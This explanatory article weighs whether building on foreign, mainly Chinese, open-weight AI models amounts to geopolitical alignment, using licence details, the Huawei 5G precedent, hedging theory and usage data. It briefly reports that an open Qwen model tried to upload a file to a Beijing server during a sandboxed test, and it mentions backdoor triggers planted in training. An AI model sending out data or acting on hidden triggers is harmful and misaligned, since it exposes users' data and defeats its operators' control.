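# Building on Foreign AI Models: When Does It Amount to Taking a Side?

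## What does it mean to build on a foreign AI model?

Building on a foreign AI model means using, adapting or reselling a model whose developer is subject to another state's laws. The practice ranges from typing a question into a chatbot to making a model the base of a national AI programme. It became a political matter in 2025, when Chinese companies released models that were close to the best American ones and free for anyone to download. Companies and public bodies now build on these models even in countries that regard China as a rival, including the United States. Many users outside the United States depend on American models, often through services that American companies run.

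Observers disagree about what building on a foreign AI model commits anyone to, and some treat it as a strategic act. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the American strategy of leading with the most advanced models may be failing against cheaper, open ones. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, presents the models as a direct challenge to the "closed" path of Western companies. On this view, each adopter adds a little to the supplier's standing, because developers who get used to a model may later buy other services from its maker.

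Others see a downloaded model as an ordinary tool, a file that runs without contact with its maker and that the user can delete and replace with another. Adopters' motives partly support this view. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), reports that users liked the models of the Chinese startup DeepSeek because they were free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many purposes. American technology companies have also widely adopted Chinese models, which suggests that adoption does not mean loyalty to Beijing. How far either view holds depends first on what the adopter does with the model.

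### Weights, openness and licences

A language model is a long calculation. The computer converts text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored values, and produces a probability for each possible next word fragment, or token. The stored values are called weights, or parameters. The developer sets them through training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a vast body of text, and a program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The trained weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

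A developer who keeps a model's weights secret offers only hosted access, which means the customer sends text to the developer's servers through an app, a website or a programming interface (API) and gets an answer back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download, and most such developers also sell hosted access.

Open weights fall short of open source as programmers use the term. Open-source software comes with source code that others can read, change and rebuild. Weights are the product of training, and reading them tells a person almost nothing. For this reason the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, wrote a separate one for AI, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, which requires the training code and detailed information about the training data along with the weights. Hardly any leading model qualifies.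 The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) surveyed 68 models and found 28 closed. Of the other 40, half had a licence that the Initiative approves, and none met its definition of open-source AI. Chinese announcements often use "open source" more loosely. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that for AI models the phrase mainly means open weights. Users can run and alter an open-weight model but cannot rebuild it or fully check what went into it.

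The licence sets out what users may do with the weights. Meinhardt and colleagues describe the two most common permissive licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, which both allow commercial use, modification and redistribution. Apache 2.0, unlike MIT, also grants rights to any patents the developer holds in the model. Other licences add conditions. The Beijing startup Moonshot AI released its 2025 model Kimi K2 under a modified MIT licence that requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model. Terms can also change between versions. Alibaba limited some of its 2024 Qwen2.5 models to research, then released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0. Franzen (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts...* that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, carries the MIT licence.

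Openness varies by release, and one family can contain both open and closed models. When DeepSeek (2026) announced a preview of its V4 models in April, it offered the weights and hosted access on the same day. Moonshot AI took longer with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, tried the model through the company's API on 23 October, when the weights had been promised but not released. They were out by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Zhipu, another Beijing company, opened GLM-5.4 to subscribers of its coding service on 23 November. The financial news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai) reported in *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) that API access would follow a safety assessment and that Zhipu planned to release the weights. Alibaba has kept its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed, a change from earlier Qwen flagships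 (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Less than three weeks after launching it, the company published the weights of a much smaller relative, Qwen4-35B-A3B (TechNode, 2026, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*).

American and European developers have shifted as well. Meta made its name in open models with Llama, but its current one has a different name, as Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) shows. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, agrees that it is the strongest American open model, though still behind the best Chinese ones. The main families, as of early December 2026, are these:

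| Family | Maker | Recent releases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | Qwen4-35B-A3B, open weights, December 2026; Qwen4-Max, hosted only, November 2026 | TechNode; Stan |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek (China) | V4.1-Flash, open weights, September 2026; updated in October | Franzen; DeepSeek |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, open weights, November 2026 | TechNode |
| GLM | Zhipu, also called Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.4, for subscribers since November 2026; weights planned | 第一财经 |
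| Llama | Meta (United States) | Now under the Muse name: Muse Spark Open, open weights, October 2026 | Meta |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI (United States) | gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, open weights, August 2025 | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Mistral | Mistral (France) | Mistral Large 4, announced October 2026; weights not yet out on 17 October | Lambert |

### From a query to a national programme

Qwen3 is a useful example because users have taken it through every stage of commitment. Alibaba first released it in April 2025, in eight sizes from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Suppose a software company in Jakarta wants to sell Indonesian banks an assistant that answers customers' questions, and starts with Qwen3.

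The lightest option is to query the model on Alibaba's servers. Alibaba then controls whatever data the company sends. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that such data may physically travel to China, where the government might gain access to it by legal or other means. Alibaba also decides which version of the model answers, and it can close the account or the service. In 2026, for example, DeepSeek redirected two older model names in its API, deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner, to the new V4-Flash, so programs that used those names were getting a different model. DeepSeek then announced that both names would stop working after 24 July. A company that queries a closed American model gives a foreign firm the same control over its data, the model version and the service.

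The company that hosts a model need not be the one that made it. Since anyone may download Qwen3, a cloud provider in Singapore could run it and sell access, and the Jakarta company's data would go to that provider rather than to Alibaba. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, markets DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa, so a customer there uses an open model but still relies on a Chinese company to run it.

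A company that self-hosts a model does without an outside host. It downloads the weights, perhaps from Hugging Face, a New York-based platform through which much of the world gets its open models, including Chinese ones, and runs them on machines it owns or rents. The hardware can be expensive. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, the largest Qwen3 model takes up about 470 gigabytes and needs a server with several specialised chips, while the smallest takes up little more than one gigabyte. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, describes a Meta model between these sizes, with 30 billion parameters, that runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card.

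Once the model runs on the company's own machines, customers' data can stay there. Alibaba cannot change the company's copy or switch it off, and the copy would still work if Alibaba withdrew Qwen3 from the internet. Only the company, the owner of any rented hardware and the Indonesian authorities can stop its use. How private the data stays depends on the network access the company gives the model. Weights by themselves only produce output, but companies often connect models to tools that act on that output, for example by opening or sending files. Stan reports that in October 2026 the AI company Cohere said an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, meaning one cut off from real systems.

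The next step is fine-tuning. The company collects examples of what it wants, such as several thousand questions from bank customers with good answers in Indonesian, and continues the training from Qwen3's published weights. This takes far less computing power than the original training because the base model already handles language. A common shortcut is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones that work alongside them. Either way, the result is a derivative, and the company decides how it develops. If the company trains on its own machines, the training examples stay with the company. The derivative still keeps whatever Alibaba's training put into the base model, except for what the new training changes.

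Distillation is another way to pass on a model's abilities. A developer collects the outputs of a strong model and trains a second model to imitate them. This does not require the first model's weights, so it also works on closed models, although their makers may forbid it in their terms of service. Distillation can mix national origins in a single product. Meinhardt and colleagues describe how DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller ones built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3. The Llama versions have an American base and learned to reason from a Chinese model. An American order of October 2026 keeps DeepSeek and its models out of federal civilian procurement, but Brand and Lambert (2026) say in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that it is unclear how the order applies to fine-tuned versions or to models trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

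The Jakarta company can now put its own name on the derivative and sell it. The banks' data goes to the company, unless a bank runs the assistant on its own servers and keeps its data there. The company issues the updates and can withdraw the product; a government can ban its sale. Alibaba's only remaining control is through the Apache 2.0 licence, which has few conditions. Anyone who passes on copies of the weights must include the licence and keep the existing notices. A company that only answers queries over the internet passes on no copies, so its customers may never see the word "Qwen". Real products do change names in this way. BOE, a Chinese maker of display panels, built its Blue Whale model on a domestic open model and uses it in its factories, according to the People's Daily article *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026).

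Selling a product also makes the company newly dependent on future models, because the banks will expect the assistant to improve. If Alibaba keeps its next good model closed, as it did with Qwen4-Max, the company can stay with an ageing base model, pay for hosted access or start again with another model family. The problem would be much smaller for a company that only queried the model, since it would have built less on top of it.

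A government goes furthest when it promotes a model or makes it the base for a national one. Singapore's national AI programme used Qwen3 as the base for version 4 of SEA-LION, a language model for Southeast Asia released in late 2025. Qwen3 covers 119 languages, which helps explain the choice for a region with so many. Singapore is in the same technical position as the Jakarta company. It can hold its own copy and train it further, Alibaba cannot switch that copy off, and users' data goes to whoever runs the model.

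A national model differs in its effect on others. It gives companies and agencies a reason to build on the same base model, and they may then buy related services from the base model's maker. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that Singapore's decision could bring customers from across Southeast Asia to Alibaba's cloud business. The decision also has publicity value for China. The same People's Daily article that describes BOE's factories presents SEA-LION as an example of how Chinese open models benefit users abroad.

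## When does choosing a technology count as taking a side?

Singapore built SEA-LION on a Chinese model but has partly kept Chinese suppliers out of its 5G mobile networks, as Kuik found in *Southeast Asian Responses to U.S.-China Tech Competition* (2024). If each choice were a declaration of loyalty, Singapore would belong to both camps. To judge such choices, it helps to know what alignment between states involves and what a technology lets its supplier do to its user.

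### Alignment and hedging

Geopolitical alignment means siding with one power against another. Scholars of international relations long described two ways for a weaker state to respond to a strong or threatening power. It can balance, resisting that power mainly through alliances and arms, or it can bandwagon, siding with the power and deferring to it politically in the hope of profit or safety. Cheng-Chwee Kuik, a political scientist at the National University of Malaysia, argues that most states between the United States and China hedge instead.

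In *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*, Kuik defines hedging as seeking insurance when the stakes are high and the future is uncertain. A hedging government tries to show that it is not taking sides. It spreads its economic and strategic ties across the rival powers and adopts policies that offset one another, such as deferring to a power on one matter and defying it on another, so that it has something to fall back on if relations with either side go wrong. Kuik classes Malaysia and Vietnam as hedgers and Australia as a balancer. A formal alliance does not rule out hedging, since Kuik also counts Thailand and Türkiye, both American allies, as hedgers.

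On this account, a single purchase is poor evidence of alignment, because the government's policy may be to buy from both powers. Official statements help little, because governments almost never say that they hedge, partly because the word sounds two-faced and partly because announcing a precaution against another state reveals distrust of it. Domestic politics makes alignment even harder to infer. In *Theorizing Hedging*, Kuik (2026) concludes that international conditions largely explain when states start or stop hedging, while domestic factors explain why they hedge in different ways. A government may pick a supplier to deliver growth it has promised at home, whatever it thinks of Beijing or Washington.

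The rival powers may still see the choice differently. In an article republished by Asia Times, Darren Lim of the Australian National University defines hedging as sending signals that leave both powers unsure how far a state shares their security interests. This definition gives much more weight to how the powers interpret a state's choices. Lim points out that a government might choose Chinese telecoms suppliers purely for cost, speed and quality, but Washington might still conclude that the choice compromises defence cooperation and step back from it. As the powers treat more economic decisions as matters of security, smaller states have less room to hedge, whatever their motives.

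In *Assessing Hedging in Trump 2.0*, Kuik (2026) describes "poison pill" provisions in Malaysia's October 2025 trade agreement with the United States that may let Washington end Malaysian neutrality unilaterally. Fulcrum's *Neutrality by Sector* adds that total trade figures are a bad guide to a country's neutrality, because heavy dependence in one sector can amount to a hidden alignment.

### Weaponized interdependence

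In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the American political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) offer an influential theory of how such dependence turns into power. They dispute the older view that economic networks spread power widely and make states depend on each other, and argue that these networks tend to become lopsided. New users join the service that most others already use, because its popularity makes it more useful to them, and the service grows into a hub that is very hard to avoid.

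Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Its founders wanted a faster and safer replacement for telex, and did not plan to give governments a weapon.

A state with authority over a hub can use it in two ways. It can collect the information that passes through the hub to learn what its adversaries are doing. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. The state can also cut others off from the hub or penalise them for using it, which is the chokepoint effect.

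To use these powers, a state needs legal or physical control over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to give the necessary orders. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, so the United States could exploit both effects only with its allies' agreement. The United States could obtain information from internet communications without its allies' consent, but in 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that it lacked the domestic institutions to cut other states off.

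They also exempt trade in commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure, because it is unlikely to give any state this kind of power. The exemption matters for AI because a model that a company queries over the internet resembles a hub, while a model stored on the company's own disk looks more like a commodity.

### Four tests

Two tests for any foreign technology follow directly from Farrell and Newman. Software needs a third test because suppliers can often change it after the customer has bought it. The fourth comes from Lim's point about how rival powers interpret economic choices.

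- Withdrawal: can the supplier state take the technology away, or make it stop working?
- Observation: can the supplier state see who uses the technology, and for what?
- Alteration: can the supplier state change how the technology behaves after adoption?
- Political reading: do other states treat its use as a political act?

Withdrawal, observation and alteration measure dependence, which exists regardless of what anyone thinks about it. A hospital that runs its bookings through a foreign company's API is exposed to that company even if no diplomat has heard of the arrangement. Political reading measures signalling, which depends on how others interpret the choice, so a government can send a strong signal by using a technology that gives the supplier no hold over it.

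The dependence tests concern the supplier state, so the company must be technically able to take an action, such as withdrawing the technology, and its government must be able to make the company take it. Withdrawal gives little leverage if the user can easily switch to something else. The test results don't prove anything about the adopter's intentions. An adopter may become dependent through carelessness, or may choose a technology for its price and find that others see the choice as a message.

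### Huawei's 5G equipment

The dispute over Huawei is the precedent American politicians most often have in mind when they discuss Chinese AI. Huawei and its smaller Chinese competitor ZTE make the radios that sit on mobile masts and the equipment that routes calls and data behind them. An installed network keeps working when its vendor leaves, but it needs spare parts, repairs and software updates for years, so the vendor's withdrawal would harm it gradually. Users' traffic passes through the equipment, and maintenance may give the vendor remote access, so the vendor could observe that traffic. It could also use updates to alter the equipment. These capabilities can worry a government even without proof that China has used them.

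Governments read each other's decisions about Huawei as political from early on. When Australia excluded the company from its 5G network in 2018, it said the decision concerned only network security, but Lim recounts that Beijing took it as a sign of hostility and President Trump praised it. Washington pressed other governments to keep Huawei out too, and the pressure went on for years. In 2023, American and European Union diplomats warned Malaysia about giving the company a role in its second 5G network, according to *China's Digital Silk Road and Malaysia's Technological Neutrality* (Carrozza and Bruni, 2023). Some adopters made the choice political themselves. When Malaysia's prime minister backed Huawei in 2019, a fellow minister explained it as a refusal to bow to Western bullies, as Chang recalls in *Why the US should not push Malaysia to pick sides*.

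A country's alliances did not always determine whether it used Chinese technology. The Strategist's *Cybersecurity and geopolitics* lists Thailand and the Philippines, both US treaty allies, among the countries that embraced Chinese technology companies. Vietnam, which is not a US ally, kept China out of its 5G networks while cooperating with it elsewhere. Chou's *Technological Hedging under 5G Securitization and De-securitization* finds that Indonesia and the Philippines both stayed open to Huawei and ZTE, although they differ widely in how threatening they consider China. Lim is probably right that governments that followed Australia usually share fewer security interests with China than Huawei's customers do, but there are large exceptions. The Philippines has been stepping up its balancing against China, but its choice of telecoms suppliers did not reflect this.

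Replacing a foreign supplier's technology can be expensive, as the United States found with Huawei and ZTE. The House Committee on Homeland Security recounts that carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying the companies' equipment because it was affordable and worked, even after a congressional committee warned in 2012 that it threatened American networks. Congress later created a programme, known as "rip and replace", to reimburse carriers for removing it. Approved cost estimates came to $4.98 billion, but Congress at first provided $1.9 billion. Shepardson reported for Reuters that some carriers warned they might have to shut down their networks without full funding. In December 2024 Congress allowed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the programme, to borrow the missing $3.08 billion. The FCC (2026) repaid the loan in September, partly with money from an auction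 of radio spectrum.

The work is unfinished. By mid-June 2026, carriers had certified complete removal for 53 of the 126 applications from companies with two million customers or fewer, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). About 35% of the carriers that sent in updates reported trouble getting replacement equipment. Others cited shortages of workers, bad weather and slow permits. The entire cost came from the American government's decision that the equipment was too risky to keep, as China had not cut anyone off. An adopter can therefore face such a cost even if the supplier state never does anything.

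European governments have recently tried to address their dependence on foreign technology while sending a weaker political signal. *The spotlight on suppliers* (Charalambous and Michael, 2026) traces the effort back to the EU's 5G Security Toolbox of 2020. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a stronger law that would have let it designate whole countries as sources of cyber risk and treat suppliers with ties to them as high-risk. EU governments have now dropped that power for fear of Chinese economic retaliation, according to Politico reporting cited in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026). They kept the power to ban or remove individual companies' equipment.

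Huawei therefore remains exposed. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) explains that the Commission's draft gives operators at most 36 months to remove high-risk suppliers' components from the key parts of mobile networks, but Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reports that governments want more leeway. The heads of 17 European operators have warned that removal could disrupt service and use up the money for building 5G and 6G networks. Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026) publicised their statement. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, which shares the operators' interest in stopping the plan.

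Reactions to the change concerned the message more than the equipment. A Chinese business group in Brussels welcomed it, while Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, complained that declining to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence. Leaving out China's name may not achieve much, however. Xinhua's *China voices serious concern over certain EU countries' ban on Chinese equipment* (2026) reports that earlier in November China's commerce ministry had already accused some EU countries of politicising technology by banning Chinese companies' equipment.

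### How far the comparison fits downloaded weights

The tests give different results for the same AI model, depending on where it runs.

| Test | Huawei 5G equipment | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded weights on the user's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Slowly, by ending parts, repairs and updates | At once | No, though the developer may keep later versions closed |
| Observation | Possible through maintenance access | Yes, for whatever the user sends | No, unless the user gives the model an outside connection |
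| Alteration | Through software updates | At any time | No |
| Political reading | Yes, by both Washington and Beijing | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Hosted access gives the developer more control than Huawei has over a mobile network. Whether the developer's government can use that control depends on its laws, in the United States as much as in China. The comparison with Huawei is weakest for self-hosted models, because self-hosting removes most of the developer's control.

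After a joint investigation, two committees of the US House of Representatives, the Committee on Homeland Security and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, nevertheless argued in November 2026 that Chinese models are spreading as Huawei's equipment did, because they are cheap, good enough and useful to customers. The committees consider models the harder case because a renamed derivative inside another product is far harder to trace than a radio on a mast. They add that replacing such derivatives can take months.

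The point about tracing is sound, but it describes a problem for the user's own government, which would struggle to find and remove a model. That problem is separate from dependence and gives the supplier state no power. A new name hides the model from Alibaba as well as from Washington, and the copy can keep running without a vendor. Months of replacement work would also be short compared with the "rip and replace" programme, which is still going on more than five years after Congress first funded it.

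Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* supports this reply with a different argument. It criticises the American habit of controlling chokepoints because open models are far harder to contain than physical supply chains, though it accepts that export controls still work on chip-making equipment. The same reasoning applies to China, since no government can cut off access to a file that thousands of people already hold. Downloaded weights are therefore similar to the commodities that Farrell and Newman exempt from their theory, but new models are not, because only a few companies can make the best ones. Distribution also has a hub, but the most important one, Hugging Face, is under American jurisdiction.

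The committees also worry that every product built on a model inherits the priorities and assumptions of the model's developers. These could spread a state's views or create security flaws, and downloading the weights does not remove them. But the developer sets them before publication and cannot change them later to put pressure on a particular government. The exception would be a hidden response planted during training, which someone could trigger later with the right input.

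The tests apply to one adopter at a time, so they do not capture a broader kind of influence. Lim observes that buyers tend to adopt the technical standards built into the products they buy. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate* makes a similar argument about models, predicting that the country whose models become the common building blocks will gain lasting influence over standards, even though each user could stop using them.

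The Huawei precedent carries over best to how rival powers interpret a choice of technology, since they can attach political meaning to an AI model as easily as to a radio mast. But they have to know which model is being used. Singapore's use of Qwen was public, while a company that uses the model under its own brand without disclosing it sends no signal until someone finds out.

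## Who builds on foreign open-weight models, and how much?

A company can run a renamed Qwen model on its own servers without telling anyone, so nobody knows how many companies do. Researchers instead count what they can see, such as downloads, traffic through marketplaces and visits to chatbot websites. Estimates of Chinese models' share of worldwide use between August 2025 and November 2026 range from about 6% to more than half, mostly because the measures count different things and partly because the market has changed so fast.

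### Downloads and derivatives

The most quoted figures come from Hugging Face. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the platform between February 2025 and February 2026, and American models 36.5%, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted only downloads within a year of a model's release and put the Chinese share at more than 45% for 2025. This method probably favours China, because its popular models are mostly recent.

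Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, and many requests come from machines. A server may download the same model every time it restarts, while a company that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand computers counts as one download. Most downloads are also of small models. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an account of Hugging Face's summer report, says that among models of known size, those with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date. Those with more than 100 billion, the kind that compete with ChatGPT and Claude, account for 1%.

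Derivatives are better evidence of building because each is a base model that someone has altered. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by the end of 2025, the most of any model family. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August 2026 count of 151,448 for Qwen, compared with 82,506 for Google's models. Hugging Face's newest report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), puts the Qwen total above 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). This fits the 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day that Hugging Face observed earlier in the year. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, about double Hugging Face's count for the same month. Alibaba may be including copies on other platforms, such as its own ModelScope.

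Many derivatives involve little work. Luong's count includes quantised copies, which store the same weights at lower precision to save memory. Unsloth, an account that publishes such copies in bulk, is one of the largest sources of derivatives on Hugging Face. Most models on the platform also have hardly any users, since 85.6% have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. But the count excludes models that companies fine-tune from Qwen and keep private.

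华尔街见闻 reports that most American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Some of these are conversions by the chip companies Nvidia and AMD, which want popular models from any country to run well on their hardware. Only a few American developers, including Nvidia (Nemotron 3) and the startup Thinking Machines Lab (Inkling), released original models of that size.

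### Traffic and spending

Marketplace data better show which models developers run. The largest public source is OpenRouter, an American service that offers models from many companies through a single API and publishes weekly rankings. It measures use in tokens, counting both the text a model reads and the text it writes. In the week to 22 November 2026, it processed 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the nine most used models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total. The other three were American and handled 19 trillion. A year earlier, only one Chinese model had made the list.

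Token counts can overstate the popularity of cheap models, partly because of software agents. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly to complete a task, usually resending the earlier instructions, files and results each time. In OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), the average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a request from a person. Agents made 21% of requests in November but used 79% of the tokens. Developers pay for the repeated text, which gives them a strong reason to choose an inexpensive model. Dataconomy also describes free promotions that raised the token count of MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model.

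In the week of 23 November, open-weight models, including American ones, handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens, but closed models took nearly three-quarters of the spending. In software implementation, the category where customers spend most, Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of spending and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%. These figures come from *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), an article from a Chinese state outlet with no obvious motive to play down China's success.

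Vercel, another American platform, measures usage in requests. Open models handled almost a third of them in June 2026, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. The different unit probably explains part of the difference from OpenRouter, although the two platforms also have different customers.

Neither platform represents the whole market. Yicai Global points out that OpenRouter's data exclude developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run themselves. The data therefore miss a large company that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, as well as a bank that self-hosts Qwen. Leaving out direct purchases undercounts the use of American models, while leaving out self-hosting mostly undercounts the use of Chinese ones, and no public data show which undercount is larger.

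### Why companies choose Chinese models

Airbnb is the best-known American adopter. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because it was "fast and cheap". The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House select committee on China wrote to Chesky in April, asking whether Airbnb accessed the model through an API, ran it on its own infrastructure or used another company's servers. The answer determines whether Alibaba could see customers' messages.

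DoorDash, an American food delivery company, gave similar reasons. Its technology chief, Andy Fang, said in July 2026 that a model from Moonshot AI offered "better quality" at a "cheaper cost" (Fortune, 2026). According to Quartz (2026), DoorDash gave the model, Kimi K2.6, its lower-level AI work. The company's research lab had found that both Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 beat the older Anthropic models DoorDash had been using, and for less money. A spokesperson said the company used both American frontier models and open-weight ones.

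This division of labour is common. 龙 describes "model routing", in which a company sends difficult work to an expensive model and simple requests to a cheap one. 龙 also cites a UBS estimate that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way by June 2026. Other American companies have gone further. The coding company Cursor used a Kimi model to build its Composer 2 agent, and the startup Lindy reportedly dropped Anthropic's tools altogether. Luong reports an investor's rough estimate that 80% of American startups build on Chinese base models, but no survey supports it.

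The committees have softened their view of why companies use Chinese models. In April they told Airbnb that companies using these models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". In their July letter to DoorDash, published in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they accepted that companies may choose Chinese models for their abilities, cost and adaptability, and to avoid depending on a few closed suppliers. They still regard the growing dependence on Chinese models as a security problem.

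These companies accept only a small performance gap. Hugging Face's autumn report, as relayed by 凤凰网, estimates that leading open models match the best closed models' scores two to five months later. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the delay at about four months. On 1 September, the top four models in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability were closed and the next four were open. The delay matters most for long tasks, and Mozilla judges that both open and closed models can do work that would take a person less than eight hours. American open models are a weaker alternative. Meta's Muse Spark Open trails the best Chinese models, as the first section noted, though Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has enough users to appear in OpenRouter's top nine.

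Price differences depend heavily on which models are compared. Luong found that in January 2026 Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, averaged over input and output, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81 and had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. The price gap between the top models was smaller by September, when Mozilla found that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one and scored three points lower.

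Suppose a travel company's assistant answers a million customers a month and writes 500 tokens to each, or about 375 English words. It produces 500 million tokens in total. At the list prices that 凤凰网 and 龙 give, the monthly bill for that output would be:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu, open) | $4.40 | $2,200 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic, closed) | $5 | $2,500 |
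| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 (Anthropic, closed) | $25 | $12,500 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, closed) | $50 | $25,000 |

The company would also pay for the text the model reads, at a lower rate per token. If it needs the best model available, GLM-5.2 looks like a bargain, and 凤凰网 reports that it beat Fable 5 in a test of web page design. But a company that only wants short answers to routine questions might be content with Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest line, and would save only $300 a month by choosing GLM-5.2 instead. Newer versions of several of these models are now on sale, so the ratios are more useful than the dollar amounts. The company could also self-host GLM-5.2 and pay for hardware instead of tokens.

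### Do countries close to Beijing use Chinese models more?

The most detailed comparison of countries is *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND. It estimates monthly visits to seven American and thirteen Chinese AI services from 135 countries. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, visits to the Chinese services reached 763 million in February, up from 136 million in December 2024, and their share of the world total rose from 3% to 13%. Visits to the American services also kept growing, and by August the Chinese share had fallen back to about 6%.

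This is far below the Chinese share of OpenRouter's traffic, partly because the RAND data are older. But the two measures already differed in August 2025, when Chinese models handled about 16% of OpenRouter's tokens. Wang and Siler-Evans counted only website visits, leaving out phone apps, APIs and self-hosted models. Their figures therefore describe ordinary people using chatbots and miss most of the ways companies build products. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Models Reportedly Hit ~15% Global Share in Nov. 2025* (2026) cites a different estimate, from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which puts the Chinese share at about 15% in November 2025, up from 1% a year earlier.

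Visiting a chatbot's website is a form of hosted access. In August 2025, about 93% of the visits RAND counted went to American services, so far more chatbot users depended on American companies than on Chinese ones.

The Chinese share rose in all 135 countries after R1, but unevenly. It went from 5.1% to 35.3% in Yemen and from 0.4% to 4.4% in the United States. The largest gains were in Russia, the Middle East, Africa and South America, and the smallest were in Europe, Australia, East Asia and South Asia. Wang and Siler-Evans describe the countries with large gains as either developing or close to China, and most of those with small gains as American allies or partners. That pattern could reflect poverty, politics or something correlated with both.

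Price probably explains only a small part of the use of Chinese models, though it is the explanation most people think of first. In a study reported by ClickOrlando (2026), Microsoft researchers credited DeepSeek's free and open models with spreading AI in the developing world. Wang and Siler-Evans found that the Chinese share was higher in poorer countries, even after they allowed for each country's earlier use of Chinese models and its political freedom. But the correlation with income per head was only −0.25, which means that income accounts for about 6% of the variation between countries. All the main services also had a free version in mid-2025, and about 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing, so price gave most people little reason to choose one chatbot over another. Limits on the free American versions may have pushed some heavy users towards DeepSeek, but there was little shift in South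 Asia, where incomes are low.

Blocked access fits the extreme cases better than price does. EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world* gives Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's share at the end of 2025, which were 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and about 43% in Russia. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in any of the three. In Ethiopia and Uganda, which are much poorer than Russia, the share was between 11% and 14%. If price were the main cause, the share should be higher in the poorer countries. The estimates are rough because Microsoft derived them from use of its own products. *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west*, a newspaper account of the same research, gives 18% for Ethiopia.

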